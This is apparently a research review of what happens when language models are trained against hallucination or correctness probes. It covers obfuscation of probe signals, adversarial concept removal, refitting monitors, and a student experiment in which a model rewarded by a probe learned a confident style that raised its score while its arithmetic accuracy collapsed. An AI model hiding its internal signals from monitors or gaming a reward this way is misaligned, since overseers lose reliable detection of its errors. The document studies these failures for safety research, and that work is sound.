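A control run trains the same model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but without information from the probe. One way to do this is to shuffle the probe's scores among the answers, which keeps the size of the rewards but breaks their link to the text. The control shows how much the model's wording and activations change without that information.

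| Test | Errors removed | Probe gaming | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check of new answers | Fewer unsupported claims | About as many as before | About as many as before |
| Old probe on saved answers, original and trained model | Little difference | Little difference | Hallucinations score lower on the trained model |
| Old probe on the original model, reading new hallucinations | Recall may fall, because the errors it missed remain | Recall falls | Recall about as before |
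| Held-out probe on new answers | Flags fall roughly in line with errors | Flags persist, unless the new wording lowers this probe's scores too | Flags persist if the model evaded only the training probe |
| Fresh probe on newly labelled answers | Works if the remaining errors leave a signal | Works if the signal survives the new wording | Works if the signal moved, near 0.5 if training erased it |
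| Control run without the probe | More errors than in the probe-trained model | Smaller change in wording | Smaller change in activations |

A real run can mix all three outcomes, and the second row is harder to interpret than it looks because genuine improvement can also change activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether negated statements about geography were true. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the models' own answers, converted to AUROC, scored only 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus, which ranked the statements largely backwards. Supervised fine-tuning raised the answers' scores to 0.99 and 1.0 while the probes stayed perfect, so a model's answers can improve greatly without any loss of the signal.

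In OLMo 2, however, part of the repair was a change in how the model represented the statement itself. When Laubrock copied only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12, 82% of the improvement transferred. A probe fitted to simple, unnegated statements ranked the negated statements backwards in both base models, but correctly when refitted on the fine-tuned models. A change on saved text is therefore evidence of obfuscation only if the fact-check shows that the errors remain.

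### Lower recall without obfuscation

Suppose the original model writes 100 hallucinations on a set of prompts and the probe catches 56 of them. Training removes 80% of those 56 and none of the 44 that the probe missed. This leaves about 11 detectable errors and the 44 others, so the probe now catches 11 of 55. Its recall has dropped from 56% to 20%, although no representation has changed and the model makes 45% fewer errors.

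In general, if the probe starts with recall R and training removes a share d of the errors it catches, the new recall is

R′ = R(1 − d) / (1 − R·d)

Recall would be 39% if training removed half of the detectable errors and zero if it removed all of them, the best result this probe could produce.

A model that had learned to hide the signal could show the same 20% detection rate, because it would still write 100 hallucinations and the probe would catch 20 of them. A fact-check would distinguish the two cases, since it would find 55 errors if training had removed errors and 100 if it had only hidden the signal. Running the trained model on the original 100 saved hallucinations would also distinguish them. The probe would still catch 56 if errors had been removed, but only about 20 if the signal had been hidden.

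Selection also affects the fresh probe, because the errors that survive training are disproportionately those whose signal was weak to begin with, such as the false associations that Cheang and colleagues' probes could barely detect. A fresh probe fitted to these errors may do much worse than the old probe did before training, even if training erased no signal. A fairer comparison fits two fresh probes on the same new answers, one to the trained model's activations and the other to the original model's. If they do about equally well, the remaining errors were already hard to detect before training. If the original model's probe does clearly better, training has weakened the signal. A gap of a few hundredths of AUROC is weak evidence of this, since probes lose about that much anyway when they read the activations of a model that did not write the text.

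The choice of text also limits what published fresh-probe results can show. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness after training with continually updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. These tests used fixed datasets or text from the original model, which rules out the selection effect and gives good evidence that the concepts remained in the activations. But they don't measure how well a probe would catch the harmful or dishonest answers that the trained models still write. The closest test to that used prompts from MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty. Fresh probes fitted to another dataset scored lower there, at 0.69 to 0.72, but they had scored only 0.73 on the original model.

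### The limits of a fresh probe

As training reduces hallucinations, collecting labelled examples of them takes more work. To collect 500 hallucinated entities, a checker has to go through 2,500 entities if one in five is hallucinated, but 10,000 if one in twenty is. The "hallucinated" labels also become less reliable. With the error rates from the planted-error test, about 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would actually be supported if the true hallucination rate were 20%, and about 79% if it were 5%. A fresh probe fitted to such labels would mostly learn the checker's mistakes, so a low score would be little evidence about the model. Human review of the flagged entities would help, but it would add to the work.

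A good probe score can also be misleading, because it may reflect what the probe has memorised rather than what is in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and fitted the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the random tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

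| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and neural-network probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations. This is one reason to keep fresh probes linear, though even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

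Control tasks that assign random tags to single words cannot be applied directly to hallucinations. Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's reasoning works when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

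For hallucinations, the obvious counterpart is to shuffle labels within each type of entity. Suppose the new answers contain 100 citations, 60 of them invented, and 100 place names, 10 of them invented. A probe that gives every citation the same high score and every place name the same low one has an AUROC of 0.77, though it cannot tell a real citation from an invented one. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels can also learn to score by entity type, so only the difference between the two probes' AUROCs is evidence about individual claims.

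Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the words is also useful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted such a classifier alongside probes for harmful requests. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the classifier 0.73. On a second set from other sources, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier 0.64, so for one of the four models the probe was only slightly better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* shows a trained model that answers a request for a bomb tutorial with a harmless recipe. A fresh probe gives its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe evidently detects the topic, so a good AUROC would not mean that it detects harmful behaviour.

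Training can also change a model's activations in ways unrelated to truth. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that the AUC of fresh probes rose by 0.16 to 0.28 after five models were fine-tuned on wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that the probes may be detecting effects of the fine-tuning instead of a stronger representation of honesty. To avoid this confusion, a fresh probe should be fitted to hallucinated and supported claims from the same trained model.

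Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and can succeed on information the model doesn't use. In Laubrock's study, for example, probes worked perfectly on base models that answered poorly. So a successful fresh probe does not show that the model "knows" it is making something up, let alone that it is hiding the fact. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. Ying and colleagues found that moving activations along truth directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while moving them along a general truth direction made it slightly less confident. Monitoring may require only that the information is present, because a developer can act on a signal that the model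 ignores.

If a newly trained probe fails, that is weak evidence that the signal is gone. The signal may be in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies a model trained with rewards to deceive, describes how a probe fitted in the wrong kind of context can fail even though the information is still there.

### What ordinary post-training does to truth directions

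Activations change whenever weights do, so a developer needs to know how much drift to expect from training that doesn't involve a probe. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a supervised fine-tuned version and the finished assistant. As a probe, they used each model's truthfulness direction, the difference between its average activations for true and false statements, and tested it on six sets of simple statements. Replacing the assistant's own probe with the base model's changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. For the fine-tuned version, the change was between −0.4 and +2.2 points. The base model's direction also still worked for steering. When they added it to a later model's activations to flip the model's verdict, its effect differed from that of the model's own direction by at most 0.04,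 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

The refusal direction is less stable. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the one found in the base model cut them only to 95%. The stability of the truthfulness direction therefore doesn't show that whatever a hallucination probe reads is also stable.

How well a probe transfers between models may also depend on where it reads. In Laubrock's experiments on judging whether a text had a human author, probes moved between base and post-trained models lost little performance at the tokens of the text. At the last token before the answer, they lost more in deeper layers. For judgments of truth and of whether reviews were genuine, Laubrock tested only this last position, and in the upper third of the network the probes typically lost 0.5 to 1.1 in d′, the distance between the two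 classes in standard deviations. A loss of 1 would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.76. Du and colleagues also read the last token, but at a layer chosen because the truthfulness signal was strongest there, which may explain their milder result. Obeso and colleagues' probes read a layer near the top of the model, on tokens the model is writing. It is unclear which of Laubrock's two positions these tokens resemble.

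The angle between an old and a new direction is a poor guide to whether training removed errors or hid their signal. Tsatsos found that instruction tuning and distillation (here, fine-tuning on another model's reasoning) rotated the direction for harmful requests by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed only by −0.011 to +0.027. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Thresholds were less robust. In the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 38% to 68% in the distilled models. Ordinary training can therefore change the number of flags at a fixed threshold.

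Post-training can also make a probe worse at detecting one kind of falsehood but not others. Ying and colleagues fitted factual-truth probes separately to base and chat versions of Llama and tested them on sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. Nobody had trained these models against a probe, so a loss of 0.12 to 0.15 on one class of errors does not prove obfuscation.

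There is less evidence on confidence. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. They found largely the same ones before and after post-training, so these neurons do not explain why post-trained models express different confidence. But the outputs do change. When Laubrock's models judged who had written a text, the standard deviation of their log-odds for texts of the same class was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training. If a hallucination probe partly measures confidence, a change of that size could shift its scores substantially.

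Most of these figures come from supervised fine-tuning or complete post-training pipelines, and reinforcement learning on its own may change much less. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints Tsatsos examined, activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. However, *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a report that probes got worse outside the domain they were trained on after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and outcome-based training can also affect a correctness probe.

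Published baselines are therefore only a rough guide, and a control run on the same model gives a better comparison. Suppose the old probe's AUROC on saved answers is 0.87 when it reads the original model, 0.85 on the control and 0.78 on the model trained against the probe. Ordinary drift accounts for 0.02 of the 0.09 drop, and the other 0.07 needs an explanation. A control trained with shuffled scores may understate ordinary drift, because it doesn't teach the model to answer more cautiously, and a change in tone can move activations. A second control could correct for this by rewarding the model using outside fact-checks until it makes about as few errors as the model trained against the probe. This second control is expensive, and each run should be repeated with several random seeds because a gap of a few hundredths could be chance.

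## Losses that send gradients through the detector

When a developer uses a probe's score as a loss, the sign of the gradient determines whether errors become easier or harder to detect. Suppose a model represents each claim by a single number h, which is 1 for a hallucinated claim and −1 for a supported one, and a probe computes p = σ(h). The probe's cross-entropy loss on the hallucinated claim is 0.31, and its derivative with respect to h is −0.27. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves the hallucinated claim to 1.27 and the supported one to −1.27, which makes them easier for the probe to tell apart. Flipping the gradient's sign moves them instead to 0.73 and −0.73, and further steps bring them together until the probe does no better than chance.

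In older work, researchers flipped the sign of the detector's gradient to train models to hide a property. Most work on hallucinations keeps the sign and makes the property easier to detect, so those results don't show what happens when a model is trained to avoid a high detector score.

### Adversarial removal

The idea of hiding a property from a classifier has a history in research on fairness. A lender might want software that reads an applicant's writing to ignore the applicant's race, although word choice gives clues to it. Adversarial removal trains a model to do its task while defeating a second classifier, the adversary, that tries to predict the unwanted attribute. Each training step works as follows:

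1. An encoder turns the text into a vector h.
2. A task classifier predicts the task label from h, and the adversary predicts the attribute from the same h.
3. The adversary's weights move so as to reduce its own loss, which makes it better at finding the attribute.
4. The gradient of the adversary's loss continues back into the encoder, but with its sign flipped and its size multiplied by λ.

The encoder's weights therefore change by

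Δθ = −η (∇L_task − λ ∇L_adv)

The first term preserves the information required for the task, and the second pushes h toward values from which the adversary predicts badly. The adversary is trained continually, so evading one fixed direction isn't enough to defeat it. If the adversary's accuracy ends up at chance, the attribute appears to be gone from h.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic attributes from a network's internal representations. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were race (inferred from dialect and location), gender and age. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

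The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% in every setting. In the sentiment model, its accuracy at predicting race was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. Using the same architecture and tweets as the adversary, this classifier reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

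| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable race signal in the sentiment model, but only about a sixth of the gender signal. Someone who checked only the adversary would have concluded that training had removed both signals completely.

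A likely reason for the gap is that the adversary has to adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, whereas a fresh classifier can train for as long as it needs on a fixed one. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from the adversary's own training tweets, with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3%. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets for which the fresh classifiers consistently predicted race correctly contained rarer words. They suggest that such words received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

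Strengthening the adversary had limited success. Using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the sentiment model, but with ten the model could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries and larger values of λ helped only in some settings. Periodically restarting the adversary with new random weights did not help.

The tweet encoder can't rewrite a tweet or change its author, so it can only reduce its loss by hiding the attribute, which is also what the researchers want. Unlike the encoder, a language model trained against a hallucination probe can write a different answer. But when the probe loss is computed on fixed answers, each update is under the same restriction as the encoder, because the text can't change.

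A LessWrong post, *the future of aligning deep learning systems will probably*, predicts that training against a probe will usually hide the signal rather than remove the behaviour. Its example is a probe for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward. The post argues that reward hacking depends on circuits throughout the model, which take a long time to change, while the probe reads a single direction, which gradient descent can easily rotate. The post offers no experiment. The tweet results support the claim that training can evade a particular classifier, but they also show that much of the signal remains afterwards.

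### What later work on erasure added

Later researchers edited the vectors directly instead of training an encoder against an adversary. *Null It Out* (2020) fits a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the part of each vector that lies along the classifier's direction, fits another classifier to what is left, and repeats. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry information about the attribute.

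*LEACE* (2023) replaced this loop with a formula. In its simplest version, which needs a label z for every vector x, the edited vector is

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁻¹ (z − average z)

where Σ_xz is the covariance between vectors and labels and Σ_zz is the variance of the labels. For a property with two values, this shifts both groups so that their averages coincide. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with hallucinated claims at (2, 2) and equally many supported claims at (0, 0), both groups move to (1, 1). Training against the single probe moved the hallucinated claims to (0, 2), where a fresh linear probe could still find them. At (1, 1) no probe can.

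The guarantee is limited because real activations vary around their averages. Suppose that after such an edit every supported claim has h = 0, while three hallucinated claims have h = 1 and a fourth has h = −3. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can have lower cross-entropy than one that gives every claim the same score. Yet h ranks the hallucinated claim above the supported one in three out of four pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC in general terms. A nonlinear classifier could separate the groups perfectly by checking whether h differs from 0.

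In practice, nonlinear classifiers can still recover concepts that erasure methods try to remove. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that linear methods protect only against linear classifiers and that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely unsolved. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared several methods, including a modern form of adversarial training, on vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. Two of the three datasets came from the same collection of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. On all three, the best earlier method still let nonlinear classifiers score 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

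The paper's own method, Obliviator, did reduce classifiers' accuracy on the attribute to chance. It minimises a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute, so it does not target any particular classifier. On the tweets, accuracy on the main task fell only slightly when the method could use the task labels. Full removal is therefore possible, at least for vectors that a separate network edits after the language model has produced them. This result does not show whether a language model could remove a signal as thoroughly from its own activations and still write well.

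Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to features merely correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens when the correlated features help classify borderline examples. Removing the information the probe uses can then damage useful features and leave part of the concept behind.

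In one example, a classifier predicts a person's profession and an adversary predicts gender. Two ways of compressing the activations leave the adversary at 50% accuracy, which is chance, and the profession classifier at 100%. One of them still uses gender, but training favors it because it separates the professions by a wider margin. The classifier may therefore still use gender even when the adversary is at chance.

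A loss that damages useful features could be worse than one that fails to remove hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues cite studies that found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about an entity. These directions also influence whether the model answers or abstains. If a hallucination probe reads the same directions, training to lower its score may make the activations for obscure entities resemble those for familiar ones. The model would then abstain less often and might hallucinate more. This is a conjecture that could be tested by fact-checking the model's answers after training.

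### Training that makes hallucinations easier to detect

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) leave the gradient's sign unchanged. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. In this setting, a hallucination is any content the passages do not support.

Ridder and colleagues built their dataset from Wikipedia facts whose references date from after May 23, 2024, too late for the models that wrote the answers to have seen them in training. They wrote prompts around these facts with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The passages in the prompt contain the answer in 2,315 cases and only similar material in the other 2,308, where the model should decline to answer. Two Llama and two Mistral models answered every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens. One person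 checked 100 responses and largely agreed with the labels (F1 of 95.4%). They used 40% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

They attach a small neural network, the detection head, to the model's middle layer and train it together with LoRA adapters on the loss

L = L_CE + λ L_BCE, with λ = 1

L_CE is the usual next-token prediction loss on the response. L_BCE is the cross-entropy between the head's score for each token and its label. The gradient of L_BCE flows from the head into the adapters in the layers below it and trains them to help the head distinguish hallucinated tokens from supported ones. Adapters above the head learn only from L_CE.

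This loss does not penalise hallucination. A hallucinated token adds only 0.01 to L_BCE if the head scores it at 0.99, but 2.3 if the head scores it at 0.1. The loss therefore rewards the model for making its errors easier for the head to detect, not for hiding them.

Detection improved as intended, with the AUROC at the middle layer of Llama-2-7B rising from 0.789 to 0.896. With Qwen3-4B, the head reached 0.933 on the test set, compared with 0.700 for a LoRA probe from Obeso and colleagues. The head had an advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on this kind of error and the LoRA probe was trained on errors about the world. On answers to questions that came with no passages, the LoRA probe did slightly better, scoring 0.72 against the head's 0.69.

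The models also hallucinated less, although the loss did not reward this. The table compares the original models with the jointly trained ones and, for Llama-2, with a version fine-tuned on reference answers without a detection loss. The two refusal rows are calculated from the overall refusal rates and answerability accuracies that Ridder and colleagues report.

| | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, joint loss | Llama-2-7B, reference answers | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, joint loss |
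|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with hallucinations | 57.0% | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| …when the passages contain the answer | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| …when they do not | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Refuses unanswerable prompts | 36% | 87% | 75% | 87% | 92% |
| Refuses answerable prompts | 10% | 4% | 58% | 3% | 1% |

Joint training taught Llama-2 to refuse the right prompts, not simply to refuse more often. The version trained on reference answers also refused many prompts it could have answered. It answered only 42% of the answerable prompts, but 61% of its responses to them count as hallucinated. Some of its refusals must therefore count as hallucinations, presumably because it often claimed that the passages did not contain the answer.

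Ridder and colleagues' design cannot establish that the clearer separation at the middle layer alone caused the drop in hallucinations, as they claim. The jointly trained model differs from the original in both its training text and its use of a detection loss. It also differs in training text from the version trained on reference answers, so that comparison does not isolate the detection loss either. The study lacks a control trained on the same labelled responses for the same number of steps with λ = 0, with a detection head fitted afterwards without letting its gradient reach the adapters. If hallucinations fell just as much in that control, the training text would explain the improvement.

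The training text might well affect the results. Qwen3-4B is not one of the four models whose answers make up the dataset, so it apparently learned from other models' responses. If Llama-2 also trained on responses from the three others, it may have learned better refusal habits by imitating them. Text alone can also change how detectable errors are. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B only on correct text from the relevant domain, with no detection loss, and a probe refitted afterwards scored an F1 of 0.89, up from 0.75. In Ridder and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on reference answers did not improve detection and in one case made it worse. The effect evidently depends on the text used, so we can't assume that the control would show no effect.

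There is nevertheless a plausible way for the detection loss to reduce hallucinations. The layers above the head receive activations in which unsupported content stands out more clearly, and they can use this to decide when to refuse. The LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues provide a hint of this. These probes combine a linear head near the top of the model with adapters in all the layers before it, and the total loss is

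L = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

L_probe again rewards correct detection. L_reg limits how much the adapters change the model's behaviour. It can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence from the original model. With the next-token loss, the adapters raised the share of hallucinated entities caught in Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers from 65% to 72%, at a threshold that falsely flags 10% of supported entities.

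When Obeso and colleagues set the regularisation very low, some of the adapted models more often expressed uncertainty instead of inventing something. They call this observation anecdotal, but it suggests that training a model to mark its errors more clearly can also change whether it makes them, even when the loss does not reward caution.

KL regularisation suppresses such changes. At λ = 0.5, the adapted version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about the same as before. A judge model preferred its answers to the original's 52.8% of the time. Detection was still much better than with a linear probe on the unmodified model. A strong KL term would therefore suit a developer who only wants a better monitor, but a developer who hopes that clearer signals will reduce hallucinations would need a weaker one, since a model that writes almost the same text as before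 will make almost the same errors. Ridder and colleagues use no KL term, so their models' answers can change freely.

### Refitting the probe during training

A developer who penalises a probe's score has to decide whether to refit the probe as the model changes. Refitting keeps the probe up to date, whereas the frozen probes in the runs on harmful requests stopped flagging harmful answers.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote the study by Obeso and colleagues, considers refitting the probe during training more worrying than keeping it frozen. He expects that a model trained against a frozen probe will usually keep enough of the signal for a fresh probe to find afterwards. If the developer refits the probe, for example every 100 steps, each new probe closes off one more place where the signal could go. Training then pushes the model towards hiding the signal from any probe,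 and Nanda thinks this will eventually make probes fail. He accepts that refitting would probably make the training more effective, and he presents his view as an intuition that needs testing.

One reader replied that each round of training has three possible outcomes: the behaviour improves, the representation moves to where a refitted probe can still read it, or the representation moves to where no such probe can read it, for example by becoming nonlinear. The reader said that a model that has moved its representation once will probably do so again, but that this makes the second outcome likely, not the third. If the third outcome was worth risking in the first round, it should also be worth risking in the next.

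Each side is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that every round of training has a 20% chance of improving behaviour, a 75% chance of producing a readable shift and a 5% chance of producing an unreadable one. A developer who trains once against a frozen probe faces those odds. One who refits the probe and continues after every readable shift will eventually reach one of the other two outcomes, with an 80% chance of improved behaviour and a 20% chance of an unreadable signal. Refitting therefore quadruples the chance of improved behaviour, but also the chance of losing the probe.

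The reply is correct that the odds per round need not get worse, but wrong to treat a readable shift as a failed attempt with nothing to lose. A developer who stops there can still train a fresh probe, which would show that the model hallucinates as much as before and could monitor it after release. Whether to continue depends on how much that ability is worth compared with a better chance of fixing the behaviour. Nanda's claim that probing will *eventually* break is also too strong given these numbers, because many runs would end in improved behaviour first.

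The available evidence does not clearly favour either side. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary is an extreme case of refitting, since it updates at every step. It weakened the signal in all four settings, as Nanda's argument predicts, but a fresh classifier still recovered some of it each time. Obliviator shows that a method aimed at all dependence can remove the rest. By contrast, in the experiments with harmful requests and dishonesty, continual refitting changed the models' behaviour, and fresh probes tested on fixed text worked about as well as they did on the original models. The signal may have survived because these models could change what they wrote, which the tweet encoder could not do.

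No published study appears to have penalised a hallucination probe's score by direct gradient and then fitted a fresh probe to the trained model. The closest work concerns other properties. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned models against toxicity probes and examined the use of several probes and retraining. They also cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by penalising a probe's predictions. Toxicity and sycophancy are easier than hallucination to change through wording alone, because a model can be polite about any subject but can't supply a fact it never learned, such as a chemist's birth year.

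The missing experiment would need two training runs from the same model, one with a frozen probe and one with a refitted probe, and fact-checks of the new answers. The fresh probes should include small neural networks as well as linear probes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such networks detect signs of hallucination that linear probes miss even in ordinary models, so they may still detect a signal that training has hidden from linear probes.

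## Rewarding a model's own correctness or confidence signal

A developer can reward a model for its score on a probe without sending any gradient through the probe. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics, where a program can check every answer, so they can see when reward and accuracy diverge. The experiment that comes closest to using a hallucination probe is a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, in which Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted a probe that predicted very accurately whether a small model would solve an arithmetic puzzle. When they used the probe's score as the only reward, the score rose almost to its maximum while the model's accuracy collapsed.

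### A probe for correct arithmetic

In the puzzle, Countdown, the model has to write an equation that reaches a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program, the verifier, gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong equation that it can parse and 0 for anything else.

Yeung and Ramaswamy started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open half-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on worked examples. They trained it for 100 steps on the verifier's reward, using a policy gradient that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same puzzle. Accuracy on 50 test puzzles rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

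Their linear probe reads layer 16 at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the equation, and predicts whether the equation will be correct. On 406 new puzzles, a probe fitted to the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.904, and one fitted after the 100 steps of training on real outcomes had 0.980. At random points in the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.562 for both models. This training therefore made the correctness signal clearer. For a model three times as large, the AUROC was 0.974 after the same kind of training.

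The trained model often wrote several equations in a row, which allowed a check for hidden knowledge. In 490 responses, it began with a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. A probe fitted at the start of each equation averaged 0.856 on the correct one and 0.154 on the wrong one. The lower score was close to the 0.088 it gave the last equation in responses that were wrong throughout. The model showed no sign of still representing its answer as correct after switching to a wrong one.

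Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers to each puzzle also raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, without any further training.

### The same probe as the only reward

In their next experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the verifier's reward with the probe's score. Run A started from the model they had trained on outcomes, and run B started from the fine-tuned model.

| | Run A, before | Run A, after | Run B, before | Run B, after |
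|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probe score in training | 0.452 | 0.991 | 0.471 | 0.990 |
| Average verifier score in training | 0.572 | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.166 |
| First equation correct, new puzzles | 55.0% | 23.6% | 29.0% | 7.3% |

The project's headline losses, 25 points for run A and 22 for run B, come from different rows. On new puzzles, run A lost 31 points and run B lost 22. The training scores probably include the verifier's credit for wrong equations, since full credit for the 7.3% that were correct plus 0.1 for each of the rest gives 0.166, run B's final value.

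By step 20 of run A, the probe score had risen to 0.561 and the verifier score had risen slightly to 0.582. They diverged only after about step 30, so a short pilot run would not have revealed the problem. In run B, the verifier score had already dropped to 0.190 by step 20, while the probe score had reached 0.863.

Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the scorer from the latest checkpoint in each round, so the probe read the activations of a recent copy of the policy, although they describe the scorer as a frozen reference model. The policy also lacked the "gradient access" to the probe that they describe, because no gradient passes through a frozen scorer. Each update could only change how likely the policy was to write each answer. Any change in the policy's activations reached the scorer at the next reload, so the reward could rise because the text had changed, because the activations had, or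 both.

The text of the reasoning did change. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stylistic marker in it, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and claims of success such as "perfect" or "this works". In the outcome-trained model, 15% of responses contained at least three kinds, and the number of kinds in a response correlated with correctness (r = 0.32). After run B, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One response gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, as a way to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68.

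A plausible explanation is that correct answers in the probe's training data tended to have this style, so the probe learned to reward the style along with the mathematics. But run B started from the fine-tuned model and is compared with the outcome-trained one, so the figures don't show how much of the style run B itself added. Yeung and Ramaswamy also didn't rewrite answers in plain prose to see whether the probe's score fell.

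The project reports no AUROC for the probe after these runs, so it is unclear whether the probe still ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Its scores were clearly no longer useful at an ordinary threshold. Run B ended with an average score of 0.990 and about 92% of its answers wrong. Even if every correct answer had scored 1, the wrong ones must have averaged about 0.989, and at most about 2% of them could have scored below 0.5. Correct answers could still have scored slightly higher than wrong ones within that narrow range. A fresh probe might also have found the signal elsewhere, but the project did not fit one to the final models.

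Yeung and Ramaswamy's reward experiment is student work that used one small model and one training algorithm, and they did not repeat it on the larger model. Arithmetic also differs from factual recall, because a model can find a correct equation by trying more combinations. Training on facts would produce fewer correct answers to reinforce, although the model could admit ignorance, which is not an option in Countdown.

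### Steering along the probe's direction

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether the model itself used the probe's direction. On 97 puzzles, they stopped the model at the end of its reasoning, added a vector along that direction to its activations, and let it write the equation. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. The table shows accuracy before and after run A, with the added vector's strength given as a multiple of the activations' average length.

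| Strength | Before, probe direction | Before, random direction | After, probe direction | After, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before run A, the gap between the two directions ranged from −7 to +2 points, which Yeung and Ramaswamy treat as no effect. After the run, the gap was 8 points at strength 1. They conclude that rewarding the probe had made its direction partly causal. As a control, they steered along another direction that correlates with correctness but was not used in the reward. Its effect never differed from that of a random direction by more than 2 points.

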